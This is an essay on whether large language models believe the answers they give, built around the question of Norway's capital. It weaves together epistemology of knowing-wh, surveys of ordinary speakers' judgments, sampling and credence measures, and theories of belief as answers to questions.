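# Whether a Language Model Believes What It Answers

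## A correct answer and what might lie behind it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developers have trained further to hold a conversation. A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Norway gets the correct answer, "Oslo". A road sign outside the city is also correct, but nobody thinks the sign believes anything. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model believes its answer. This matters in practice because a user who thinks the model believes that Oslo is the capital will expect it to reject a wrong answer, and to book a flight to Oslo when asked for one to Norway's capital.

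In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject as too simple the argument that a model that reliably names a country's capital knows the capital, and therefore believes it, because knowing something means believing it. They use Paris as their example, but the argument applies equally to a model that answers that Oslo is the capital of Norway. People learn about the world from dictionaries, and they learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but dictionaries and snow carry this information without knowing anything. A model might carry information about Norway in the same way, in which case only the user would have a belief about its capital.

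One possibility, the no-commitment hypothesis, is that the model produces the word "Oslo" without committing itself to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a strong form of it in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on what she intends. They argue that the same holds for every expression, since any string of marks could have endlessly many interpretations. On their view, language models have no such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning, even if readers can form true beliefs from them. Both premises are open to dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey replies on which a model's words refer to things because they inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. The premise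 that models lack the relevant attitudes is close to what is in question here. But even if these replies succeed, they show only that "Oslo" in the model's output names a city, as it does on the road sign, and not that the model believes its answer.

On the tied-answer hypothesis, the model does hold an answer to "What is the capital of Norway?", but the answer is tied to that question and close variants. A schoolchild who has memorised a list of countries and capitals may be in this position. She says "Oslo" at once when she hears "Norway" but can't say which country Oslo is in when asked.

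According to the belief hypothesis, the model believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway and can use this belief whatever question comes up. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reports support for a version of this hypothesis, finding that a single quantity inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, read as a degree of belief, helps an observer predict its responses to new prompts. Whether that is enough for belief depends on one's theory of belief. Different hypotheses may also be true of different answers from the same model. It might believe that Oslo is the capital of Norway but have only a tied answer about the seat of some obscure district.

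### Propositions and questions

The belief hypothesis adds a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe, doubt and so on, and that are true or false in the first instance. "Oslo is the capital of Norway", "Norway's capital is Oslo" and the Norwegian "Oslo er hovedstaden i Norge" are different strings of words that express one proposition, which Ingrid can assert and Tom can deny. A language model receives and produces the strings, but this doesn't settle whether anything in the model corresponds to the proposition they express.

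The user in the example, however, asked a wh-question, one with a word such as "who", "what", "where" or "why", rather than stating a proposition. A yes-or-no question, such as "Is Oslo the capital of Norway?", has two possible answers, and both are given in the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* explains, a question with "what" or "which" may have indefinitely many. It also assumes something, in this case that Norway has exactly one capital. On most theories the answers are propositions, so "Oslo" is short for "Oslo is the capital of Norway", though the logician Pavel Tichý held that the name alone can be the answer.

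English grammar also distinguishes knowing from believing. We can say that someone knows what the capital of Norway is, but not that someone "believes what the capital of Norway is". The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski, following earlier work in linguistics, notes that the verb "believe" takes propositions but not questions.

Yes-or-no questions and wh-questions have different weaknesses as tests of a model. A yes-or-no question supplies the candidate answer, so a model can get half of a balanced set right just by agreeing. A wh-question such as "What is the capital of Norway?" makes the model produce the answer itself, but a strong habit of putting "Oslo" after "capital of Norway" is enough to get it right.

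### How a model arrives at "Oslo"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

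The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across trillions of words from books, websites and other sources, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, to improve its predictions. Some of that text is contradictory. An atlas from before 1925 gives the capital of Norway as Christiania or Kristiania, Oslo's older names, and some pupil has surely written "Bergen" online. A model that only learns to continue such text tends to reproduce the mistakes where they are likely, which is why Hofweber and colleagues doubt that anyone should demand consistency of it. A 2022 article, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, supports their view. It reviewed work on the pretrained models of the time and found that the models' judgments shifted with context and tended to be inconsistent when taken together.

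The chatbots people use have also gone through post-training. Developers train the pretrained model on examples of good replies and then reward it for the kinds of answer human raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues think this may matter for belief, because if raters reward truth, the model's internal states have a function beyond matching text. They also acknowledge the objection that raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true.

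Saying that a model just predicts tokens doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the attempt to settle it this way the redescription fallacy. The description leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

Three more features of language models matter for the tests. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who look for a belief inside a model often look in the activations, because these depend on the text, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. A new conversation normally starts without the old one, so an answer that came from something the user said earlier may disappear. Finally, many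 current models write out reasoning before they answer. This can improve the answer, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

### Ninety-seven answers out of a hundred

How often a model gives the same answer depends partly on a setting called temperature, so the frequency can't be read directly as the model's confidence. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Norway in a hundred separate conversations, and at T = 1 the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.80 and "Bergen" 0.20, which are odds of 4 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) At T = 0.4 the exponent is 2.5, the odds become 4^2.5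 = 32 to 1, and "Oslo" comes up about 97 times. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the tester would see "Oslo" every time.

Setting T = 1 removes this distortion, but the probability still belongs to a word at a particular place in a text, which is a deeper problem. If the tester asks for a full sentence, the model will probably begin with "The", and the probability of "Oslo" as the next token falls almost to zero, even though the facts about Norway are the same. Hofweber and colleagues point out that next-token probabilities don't attach to propositions the way credences (degrees of belief) do.

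Now take two models, both sampled at T = 1, and ask each of them four questions a hundred times.

| Question | Answer counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Norway? | "Oslo" | 97 | 97 |
| Is Oslo the capital of Norway? | "Yes" | 96 | 71 |
| Is Bergen the capital of Norway? | "Yes" | 2 | 58 |
| Oslo is the capital of which country? | "Norway" | 95 | 40 |

A tester who stops after the first row can't tell the models apart. The other rows support the tied-answer hypothesis for Model B. Model A answers as one would expect a believer to, but it might instead have learned four separate answers, since all four questions are common. A tester would need to ask less familiar questions to find out which.

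Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from tokens to propositions. Ask the model whether p is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and ignore everything else. The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If the model assents with probability 0.60, dissents with probability 0.20 and replies evasively with probability 0.20, its credence in p is 0.75. If we assume that Model B only ever replies "yes" or "no", the formula gives it a credence of about 0.71 for Oslo and 0.58 for Bergen. Norway has one capital, so the two should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.29. The formula doesn't settle whether Model B is an incoherent believer or not a believer at all. It also measures only what the model reveals when asked, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and fails for a model that lies.

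### Consciousness and other people's beliefs

Whether a model is conscious is a different question from whether it believes what it answers. Consciousness means having experiences, and a person in dreamless sleep presumably has none but still believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway. Some philosophers think that only a conscious being can have beliefs, but a tester can check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another without settling that dispute. Millière and Buckner treat the two questions separately.

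Having beliefs is also easy to confuse with keeping track of other people's. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford built KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that tests, among other things, whether a model can acknowledge a belief the user has just stated. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gave the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the 10% claim is a myth instead of answering "10%".

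*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports tests of 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe that…". When the belief was Mary's instead of the user's, the drop was 1.6%. This contrast suggests that the models could follow the idea of a false belief, but that something about the belief being the user's own interfered.

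In a follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave KaBLE questions to ten downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and varied the wording in 18 ways. With "I vaguely remember that…", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I believe that…" the gap was 28 points, and with "I seriously doubt that…" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This suggests that the models were often checking the claim when the question was about the user. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four plain verbs of belief. Models differed widely. For false claims after "I believe", Gemma 3 27B was right 97% of the time without the instruction, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose from 33% to 96% with it. Nguyen and Salim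 did not test the leading companies' closed models.

So a poor score on KaBLE is not evidence that a model lacks beliefs of its own. If anything, the model seems to have some kind of judgment about the claim and to state it without being asked.

Skill with the concept of belief doesn't show that a model has beliefs, either. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert. The models largely recognised the oddity, and most accepted the sentence much more readily when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But what each model would say in a given state of mind didn't match what it inferred about a speaker who said the same thing. The Qwen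 models and Haiku mentioned Moore, the philosopher who described the paradox, more than 89% of the time in their written reasoning, so they had apparently learned the paradox as a known fact about sentences.

Anyone who has to judge a particular model can take the remaining steps in order. The first is to consider how people ordinarily talk about knowledge, because knowing what the capital is may differ from knowing that Oslo is the capital. The second is to consider the proposal that a belief is always an answer to some question. The tester can then choose a standard for belief and start testing. The tester reverses and rephrases the question, asks the model to judge right and wrong answers, checks what else it concludes from its answer, and sees whether it gives the same answer when challenged and in a new conversation. The last two steps are to look for the belief in the model's activations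 and then to check whether the answer guides the model's decisions.

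## Knowing the answer and knowing that something is so

A user who says that ChatGPT knows what the capital of Norway is attributes knowledge-wh to it, meaning knowledge of the answer to a question. Knowledge-that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge that a stated proposition is true, such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway." Philosophers have mostly written about knowledge-that, but ordinary speakers may talk more about knowledge-wh. In *Knowing the Answer*, Jonathan Schaffer (2007) counted Google hits and found about four times as many for phrases like "knows where" and "knows who" as for "knows that" (58.6 million against 14.5 million), though he admits such counts are crude.

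One reason to say that someone knows the answer, without saying what it is, is that the speaker may not know it. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues point out in *Knowledge before Belief* that someone can say "Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper" without knowing where to buy one himself. To say which fact Suzy knows, he would have to name the shop. Similarly, someone who sends a friend to a chatbot can say it knows the answer without being able to give that answer himself.

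### The standard picture

Suppose that a shop called Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, and that Janna knows it does. On the standard picture, she therefore knows where to buy an Italian newspaper, because the proposition she knows answers the question. Schaffer quotes a rule from James Higginbotham, a philosopher of language, which in plain notation is

s knows Q if and only if there is a proposition p such that s knows that p, and p answers Q.

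Here s is the person, Q is the question, and an answer has to be true to count.

Other versions of the picture differ over which answers s must know, but nearly all accept the reduction thesis, the claim that whether someone has knowledge-wh depends only on which answers they know to be true. Formally, let K(s, Q) be the set of true answers to Q that s knows. Given the same facts, if K(s, Q) = K(t, Q), then s knows Q if and only if t knows Q. Phillips and George (2016), in *Non-Reducibility with Knowledge wh*, find some variant of the thesis in virtually every account of knowledge-wh.

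The thesis is attractive mainly because it explains why we use one verb for both kinds of knowledge. In the ordinary sentence "Ingrid knows that the ferry is late and where it leaves from," a single "knows" covers both a proposition and a question. Schaffer, who rejects the thesis, uses sentences like this to argue that "know" has a single meaning. He adds that French and German have more than one verb for "know" but use the same one for propositions and questions.

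### One true answer or all of them

Higginbotham's rule requires only one answer, which seems too little for some questions. Suppose Ann and Bill passed an exam and Chris did not. A teacher who knows only that Ann passed doesn't know who passed. The linguist Lauri Karttunen (1977) took a question to stand for a set of true propositions that, as Pafel (1999) puts it, together make up the complete true answer. On this view, knowing who passed means knowing, of each person who passed, that he or she passed. Linguists call this the weakly exhaustive reading.

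Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof defended a stricter requirement, the strongly exhaustive reading, on which the teacher must also know of everyone else that they didn't pass. The table applies the three requirements to four teachers, assuming that their true beliefs count as knowledge.

| What the teacher believes | Knows at least one true answer | Knows every true answer | Also knows which answers are false |
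|---|---|---|---|
| Ann passed | yes | no | no |
| Ann and Bill passed | yes | yes | no |
| Ann and Bill passed, Chris didn't | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann, Bill and Chris passed | yes | yes | no |

Which requirement applies seems to depend on the question. Moyer and Syrett (2018) observe that the classic examples where one answer is enough are "where" questions, while the classic examples that require every answer are "who" questions. The purpose of asking probably matters too, since a traveller who wants a newspaper needs to know of only one shop that sells them. The choice of requirement makes little difference for the capital of Norway, because there is only one true answer, and anyone who knows that it is Oslo and that a country has one capital can rule out Bergen.

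The teacher in the last row is a problem for this scheme. She knows every true answer, so on the weakly exhaustive reading she knows who passed, yet she also wrongly thinks that Chris passed. In *Embedded interrogatives*, Roelofsen, Theiler and Aloni (2014) discuss a similar observation about telling by the linguist Benjamin Spector. If John tells Mary that Ann and Bill passed, and says nothing about Chris, he has told her who passed. If Peter tells her that all three passed, he has not told her who passed, although he has told her everything John did.

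### Janna and Rupert

George (2013), in *Knowing‐‘wh’, Mention‐Some Readings, and Non‐Reducibility*, used a case of this kind against the reduction thesis itself. In Roelofsen and colleagues' version, Newstopia and Cellulose City sell Italian newspapers and Paperworld does not. Janna knows that Newstopia sells them and has no opinion about the other shops. Rupert also knows that Newstopia sells them, but he wrongly believes that Paperworld does too. George judges that Janna knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper and that Rupert doesn't.

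If that is right, the reduction thesis is false, because Janna and Rupert know exactly the same true answer. Changing the number of answers required doesn't help. If one answer is enough, both know where to buy a newspaper, and if all the answers are required, neither does, since neither knows about Cellulose City. They differ in that Rupert believes a false answer, and K(s, Q) contains only true answers that a person knows.

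Much here depends on a judgment about an unusual case, and Phillips and George tested whether ordinary English speakers share it. *Knowledge wh and False Beliefs* (2018) reports six experiments and concludes that both the presence of false beliefs and their proportion affect whether people accept that someone knows the answer. The 2016 handout gives figures for five experiments, in which participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, rated their agreement with a sentence from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

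In the basic story, Sue is looking for an Italian newspaper, and her usually reliable friend Bob tells her where to find one. In one version he names only Newstopia, and he is right. In another he also names PaperWorld, which turns out to sell stationery. In a third he names only PaperWorld. The table shows average agreement in four of the experiments.

| Sentence | Participants recruited | All beliefs true | One true, one false | All beliefs false |
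|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue knows where she can buy an Italian newspaper | 103 | 6.23 | 4.88 | not tested |
| The same, in three wordings | 989, shared with the next row | 6.24 | 4.24 | 1.97 |
| Sue doesn't know where she can buy one | | 2.84 | 3.50 | 5.66 |
| Bob knows where Sue can buy one (they share no language) | 257, including a group with a shared language | 6.63 | 5.21 | not listed |
| Sue knows that she can buy one at Newstopia | 161 | 5.94 | 5.64 | 2.86 (asked about PaperWorld) |

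In the largest experiment, the false belief lowered agreement that Sue knows where to buy a newspaper by about two points. Participants in the mixed case rated "Sue knows where" 4.24 and "Sue doesn't know where" 3.50, both close to the midpoint of 4. When Sue had only false beliefs, they clearly rejected the first sentence and accepted the second. So George's verdict on Rupert is firmer than the one most people would give. The drop in agreement is still a problem for the reduction thesis, which implies that the false belief should make no difference.

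The last row of the table shows how participants judged whether Sue knows *that* she can buy a newspaper at Newstopia. The false belief about PaperWorld made a difference of only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but would be unlikely to miss one of two points. This result counts against a reply a defender could make, that Sue doesn't know about Newstopia either because she relies on Bob for both shops and his mistake about one might undermine what she learned from him about the other.

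Another defence is that "Sue knows where" is true but unhelpful, and that people agree with it less because someone who followed her advice might end up in a stationery shop. Phillips and George tested this with a case where the knowledge is useless either way. Bob speaks only Cantonese and Hungarian, and Sue speaks only Italian and English, so she can't ask him anything. Participants found it about equally useful for Sue to hear that Bob knows where to go, whether his beliefs were all true (3.93) or mixed (3.46). But their agreement that he knows still fell from 6.63 when his beliefs were all true to 5.21 when they were mixed. This is strong evidence against the usefulness explanation, though Phillips and George grant that some other account of why a true sentence sounds wrong might succeed.

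### Adding a condition on false beliefs

The obvious repair is to say that knowing the answer takes two things, knowing enough true answers and not believing any false ones. George proposed this for questions where one true answer is enough, and Spector and others for questions that call for all of them. Roelofsen and colleagues combine the two proposals by defining what they call a suitable answer. A body of information is a suitable answer to a question if it

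1. establishes at least one true answer (or every true answer, on the more demanding reading), and
2. establishes no false answer.

Knowing where one can buy an Italian newspaper then means being in a state of information that is itself a suitable answer. "Newstopia sells them" meets both conditions. "Newstopia and Paperworld sell them" establishes everything the shorter statement does but fails the second condition. So a person can stop knowing the answer by coming to believe more, even if she forgets nothing.

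The definition also explains a contrast with certainty. Rupert can be *certain* where one can buy an Italian newspaper even though he is wrong about Paperworld. Roelofsen and colleagues account for this by requiring only that what he is certain of would be a suitable answer in some possible situation, such as one where Paperworld does sell newspapers.

Strictly speaking, this repair gives up the reduction thesis, since false beliefs now matter as well as known answers, but it keeps the more general idea that knowledge-wh depends on which propositions a person knows and believes. The condition also doesn't fit the experimental results, because it makes no distinction between one false belief and ninety-nine. In the remaining experiment in the handout, Bob told Sue about three shops and was right about three, two, one or none of them. Agreement that she knew where to buy a newspaper fell at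 every step, to just below the midpoint (3.77) when two of the three were wrong. Sue also knew fewer true answers as her errors increased, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the errors caused the drop. Together with the others, though, it favours a graded condition. Phillips and George suggest that enough of the person's beliefs about the answer must be true, with context determining how many are enough.

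For a language model, the corresponding question is whether it accepts "Bergen" as well as "Oslo". A tester has to offer it both to find out.

### Which alternatives the question leaves open

Schaffer argues against the reduction thesis without appealing to false beliefs. Suppose George W. Bush is on television. The question of whether Bush or the singer Janet Jackson is on television has the same true answer as the question of whether it is Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian who impersonates him. If knowing the answer to a question is just knowing the proposition that answers it, anyone who knows the answer to one of these questions knows the answer to the other. Yet almost any viewer can tell Bush from Jackson, while perhaps only someone close to Bush can tell him from Ferrell if the impression is good enough.

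The same thing happens in multiple-choice exams, where changing the wrong options can turn an easy question into a hard one. A pupil might pick Oslo over Nairobi at once but hesitate between Oslo and Bergen. Schaffer thinks every question is in effect multiple choice, since even "Who is on television?" has a range of possible answers supplied by the context.

He concludes that knowledge relates a person, a proposition and a question. To know who is on television is to know that Bush is, *as the true answer to that question*. Because he thinks that "know" has one meaning, he extends this to knowing that something is so. Suppose someone can tell a goldfinch from a raven but not from a canary. "She knows that there is a goldfinch in the garden" seems true if the question is whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, but false if the question is whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. Some philosophers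 make a similar claim about belief, which the next section covers.

The main objection is that the context changes between Schaffer's two sentences. As Brogaard (2009) explains it in *What Mary Did Yesterday*, mentioning an impersonator raises the standard for knowing that Bush is on television. By that higher standard, the ordinary viewer doesn't know that it is Bush, so she doesn't know whether it is Bush or Jackson. By the lower standard that we apply when the alternative is Jackson, she does know that it is Bush, so she knows whether it is Bush or Ferrell. If the standard stays fixed, she has both pieces of knowledge or neither, as the reduction thesis says.

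Brogaard supports this with a derivation. If the viewer knows that Bush is on television, she can infer that Bush or Ferrell is on television. Schaffer accepts that, in a fixed context, someone who knows that something is so also knows whether it is so. Brogaard concludes that the viewer knows whether Bush or Ferrell is on television. The last step is doubtful, because a person can know that one of two people is on television without knowing which. Brogaard considers this difficulty, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and argues that it disappears if we assume that Bush is on screen. Schaffer denies that knowledge of an answer carries over from one set of alternatives to another in this way. But Brogaard's explanation of the example is plausible even without the derivation.

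It is less convincing for another of Schaffer's examples, in which no impersonator or other far-fetched possibility has raised the standard. Someone has left his keys on the table. He can't remember whether he left them there or by the phone, but he remembers that he didn't put them in the fridge. It is true that he has forgotten whether the keys are on the table or by the phone, but it seems false that he has forgotten whether they are on the table or in the fridge.

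A defender of the reduction can say instead that the two questions have different full answers. "On the table and not by the phone" answers one, and "on the table and not in the fridge" answers the other. The man with the keys knows neither full answer, but he knows that the keys aren't in the fridge, which may be enough to explain the contrast. *Knowledge wh and the problem of convergent knowledge*, a reply to Schaffer, argues that reductionists have an obvious response once they notice that a wh-question can have more than one true answer. This defense works less well for the television case. A viewer who really knows that the man on screen is Bush could easily work out that he isn't Ferrell, so the defender still has to explain why the question about Ferrell seems so much harder.

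Brogaard gives her own counterexample to the simple form of the reduction. John is upset because Mary left. Alice knows that Mary left but thinks that John is upset because he failed logic. "Mary left" is a correct reply to "Why is John upset?", but Alice doesn't know why John is upset. The natural response is that the reply is short for "John is upset because Mary left", which Alice doesn't know. Brogaard finds this response questionable, but it fits the view that "Oslo" is short for a whole proposition about Norway. *What you know when you know an answer to a question* suggests, more radically, that some answers, unlike facts, depend for their identity on the questions they answer. Knowing such an answer might not be knowing a fact that someone could state apart from the question.

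### Knowing without believing

Most philosophers hold that knowing that something is so requires believing it, so nobody can know that Oslo is the capital of Norway without believing it. But a true belief isn't always knowledge, because it can be true by luck. Phillips and colleagues give the example of John, who believes he has a house key in his pocket. The key he is thinking of has fallen out, but another key he had forgotten about is in the other pocket. His belief is true, but he doesn't know that he has a key.

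In *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966), the philosopher Colin Radford argued that knowledge doesn't require belief. He imagined a French-Canadian named Jean who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean gets several dates right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, although he thinks he is guessing. He learned these dates long ago but has forgotten doing so. Radford thought that Jean knew when Elizabeth died, because he had learned the date and retained it, but didn't believe it, because he had no confidence in his answer.

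Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel put a version of this case to ordinary speakers in *Knowing That P without Believing That P* (2013). Their examinee, Kate, has studied the date of Elizabeth's death thoroughly, but she panics as time runs out and writes down the correct year, feeling that she is only guessing. Most participants said that Kate knew the date, and far fewer said that she believed it. Participants also attributed knowledge more often than belief in other stories, including one about an absent-minded driver who has learned that a bridge is closed but heads for it out of habit.

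One reply is that "believe" is ambiguous. David Rose and Schaffer, in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2013), distinguish occurrent belief, which is before the mind at the moment, from dispositional belief, which is stored and can be drawn on. Panic keeps Kate from consciously believing the date, but she still has the stored belief, and Rose and Schaffer report experiments in which people attribute it to her once the question makes the distinction clear. Wesley Buckwalter, Rose and John Turri, in *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2015), distinguish thin belief, which is little more than storing information as true, from thick belief, which also involves something like endorsement or emotional commitment. They argue that knowledge requires only thin belief.

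D. M. Armstrong had already suggested that Radford's examinee believes the date without realizing it. One could also argue that Jean has the right answer but not knowledge, because he can't tell his memories from his guesses. The appeal to stored belief seems to me the strongest of these replies for Kate, who learned the date by ordinary study and would presumably give it again with confidence the next day. Jean is harder to explain this way, because he would go on calling his answer a guess.

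Survey answers may not show whether knowledge requires belief. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that people don't work out what someone knows by first working out what they believe. Non-human primates, they conclude, attribute knowledge but not belief, children understand knowledge earlier than belief, and adults judge what others know more quickly than what they believe. Survey participants may therefore decide that Kate knows the date without considering whether she believes it. But these findings are about how people attribute knowledge. Knowing the date could still require believing it, just as a square has equal diagonals even if someone recognises it without thinking about them.

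### From a known answer to a believed proposition

With these pieces in place, the argument from a model's knowledge to its beliefs has three premises.

1. The model knows what the capital of Norway is.
2. Whoever knows the answer to a question knows, of some proposition that truly answers it, that it is true.
3. Whoever knows that a proposition is true believes it.

Since the only true answer is that Oslo is the capital of Norway, it follows that the model believes this proposition.

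Premise 2 is only half of Higginbotham's rule, and George's case doesn't challenge that half. Rupert knows a true answer and still doesn't know where to buy a newspaper, so knowing a true answer isn't sufficient, but it is necessary on all the repaired accounts. By the same reasoning, a model that wavers between Oslo and Bergen might not know what the capital is and still have beliefs about it, as Rupert has beliefs about shops. Schaffer would accept premise 2 with the qualification that the model knows the proposition as the answer to this question. Someone who wants to reject the premise outright could adopt the suggestion that what one knows, in knowing some answers, is inseparable from the question, which would fit the tied-answer hypothesis.

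Radford's case is a reason to reject premise 3. The replies to Radford save the premise but weaken the conclusion. If knowledge requires only stored or thin belief, the argument shows at most that the model has stored the proposition as true. That isn't enough for a user who expects the model to stand by its answer.

Premise 1 needs the most support, because a correct answer isn't yet knowledge, as the dictionary and the tracks in the snow showed. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether we can say that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, truly knows that the Earth is round. They find that research on language models uses the word "know" inconsistently and with gaps when compared with definitions in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. They set out five definitions that a tester could apply to a model:

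- true belief that coheres with the model's other beliefs
- true belief with a justification
- knowledge as a basic state, which is not a kind of belief with something added
- true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as being moved by the truth
- knowledge as what supports correct predictions

They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they prefer and whether language models can know anything.

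The definition of knowledge affects whether the argument can establish anything new. If knowledge is justified true belief, a tester has to establish that the model believes that Oslo is the capital before she can assert premise 1, so the conclusion adds nothing to what she has already established. The argument can support a conclusion about belief only if she can establish knowledge without first establishing belief, for example from the model's success in using the fact to make predictions.

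Some kinds of knowledge may not involve belief. In *What Do Large Language Models Know*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies developed the idea for cases like grammar, where speakers follow rules they can't state. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state causes all the behaviour that fits the rule, rather than a separate state for each case. A model might meet this condition for the capital of Norway if one internal state caused its answers to many different questions about Oslo. Tacit knowledge in this sense doesn't require belief, so premise 3 would not apply to it.

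## Belief as an answer to a question

On the tied-answer hypothesis, a model that gives "Oslo" as the capital of Norway holds that answer only for this question and close variants. Some philosophers argue that people's beliefs work in much the same way. On their view, a belief is always an answer to some question, and a person may fail to use it when a different question comes up. If they are right, the model could believe that Oslo is the capital even though its answer is tied to a few similar questions.

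*Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) gives the example of Juliet, who comes home to a note about a caller who sounded upset. The start of the caller's phone number is smudged, but she recognises the last four digits, 6300, as Romeo's and goes to see him. Nobody answers the door, so she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and realises she can't remember the rest.

It is hard to say whether Juliet believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300. On the traditional principle, which Hoek traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, believing p involves a general disposition to act on p. If Juliet has the belief, she should be able to finish dialling, and if she lacks it, she had no reason to go to Romeo's house. She didn't forget anything on the way, since she couldn't have recited the digits at home and could still recognise them in the booth. Hoek argues that she faced two different questions. She could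 answer the one she faced at home, which was whose number ends in 6300, but not the one she faced in the booth, which was what the last four digits of Romeo's number are.

People often fail to recall or use what they know. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. A friend of Egan's lost power during a film and went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same electricity. The friend knew that computers need power but didn't think of it then.

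### A table of what is available for each task

One response is to describe a mind by listing what information is available for each task. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which lists the same entries by number. Both books contain the same information, but only the reverse book makes it easy to find the name behind a number, which is why early computer hackers prized it.

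Human memory is similar. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't come up with her name when asked who lives there. In another of their examples, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard.

| Person | Task | Information available |
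|---|---|---|
| Jack | Give the apartment, given the name | Beatrice Ogden is in 23-H |
| Jack | Give the name, given the apartment | nothing relevant |
| Witness | Recognise the perpetrator | he had a thin, bearded face |
| Witness | Describe him to a sketch artist | he had a fat, beardless face |

Given what a person wants, the table predicts more of what they will do than a plain list of beliefs does. If "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" is on Jack's list, he should be able to answer both questions, and if it isn't, he should be able to answer neither. Calling the witness confused doesn't help, because the word would also apply to a second witness who picked out beardless men but described a bearded one.

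Elga and Rayo don't think having information available for one task is enough for belief. As a rule of thumb, they would attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of what ordinary people expect of someone who has that belief. They also warn against dividing tasks too finely. A table with a row for every possible wording of every question would only list Jack's responses without explaining any of them.

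Hoek objects that the tasks in such a table are in principle independent of what the person believes, so nothing about a belief indicates when the person will use it. We explain why Mary eats beans every day by saying that she thinks they keep her healthy. If beliefs guided people only on special occasions, we would expect her to eat beans only then. Hoek wants the content of a belief to determine when a person will use it.

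### Dividing the possibilities

Seth Yalcin had proposed a suitable kind of content in his doctoral thesis, *Modality and inquiry* (2008). He argued that states of belief are relative to an inquiry, which is a way of dividing up the ways the world could be. Five simplified possibilities can illustrate Hoek's version.

| Possibility | Capital of Norway | Country with Oslo as its capital |
|---|---|---|
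| 1 | Oslo | Norway |
| 2 | Bergen | Denmark |
| 3 | Bergen | none |
| 4 | Trondheim | Denmark |
| 5 | Trondheim | none |

A question sorts the possibilities into groups called cells. Two possibilities share a cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. "What is the capital of Norway?" has the cells {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. "Oslo is the capital of which country?" has the cells {1}, {2, 4} and {3, 5}. An answer selects one or more cells, and a belief is a question paired with an answer to it. Someone who answers "Oslo" to the question about Norway selects {1}, and so does someone who answers "Norway" to the question about Oslo. The two beliefs are true in exactly the same possibilities, but they are different because they answer different questions.

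How a belief guides action depends on which question a choice raises. Each option a has a value a(w) in each possibility w. A choice raises a question Q if the value of every option is constant within each cell of Q, so that a complete answer to Q settles the value of every option. Someone who believes answer A to Q is disposed, in any choice that raises Q, to reject an option b if there is another option a such that a(w) > b(w) for every w in A.

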